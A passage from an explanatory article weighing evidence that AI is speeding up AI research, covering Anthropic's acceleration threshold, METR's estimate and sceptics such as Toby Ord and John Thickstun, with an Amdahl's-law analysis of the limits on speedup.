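Anthropic changed its position too. In August, it said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data, but the uncertainty was much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in its latest share-sale filing that it has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. It says it is evaluating the implications but has not said what it will do.

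### The sceptics' arguments

John Thickstun of Cornell considers using AI to help build the next models a long-established practice. He told the Associated Press that attempts to have models train and improve new systems have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. The experiments with small training recipes support his assessment, because the agents mostly adjusted and combined known methods.

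In the same Los Angeles Times article, Anthony Aguirre replied that companies are now much closer to the bigger leaps. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. He cited Anthropic's index and how much faster AI works than people do. The index does show a change within a few months, which the long history of AI assistance can't explain. But it measures who carries out the work, not whether the ideas are new.

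Anthropic argues that progress rarely needs leaps. It also argues that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, its staff could spend their time setting directions, which is a small part of the work, and steer far more research than before. Anthropic calls this compounding acceleration, but the argument supports only a large, limited gain. If setting directions is 5% of the work and people do it no faster than before, Amdahl's law allows at most a 20-fold speedup.

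Progress could also stall, which Anthropic includes among its possible futures because growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-curve. Better judgement might require a new design for AI models, or there might not be enough chips or electricity. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because no ability it can measure has levelled off so far. This is weak evidence, since abilities wouldn't level off early in an S-curve either.

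The philosopher Toby Ord questions whether the pace has doubled. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that, he finds from Anthropic's test scores that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Shlegeris replies that METR didn't rely mainly on those scores, which are just the part of the analysis that Anthropic didn't redact. Rodriguez adds that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked part of the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

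AI could still have a considerable effect under Ord's figure. If AI accounted for 80% of the smaller increase, it would multiply the pace of progress by about 1.3. Under the rule that Redwood Research used, AI would have to make researchers about 2 times as productive to have this effect, instead of the 3.5 times that corresponds to METR's estimate. Even with that gain in productivity, the case that each new model speeds up the next would be much weaker.
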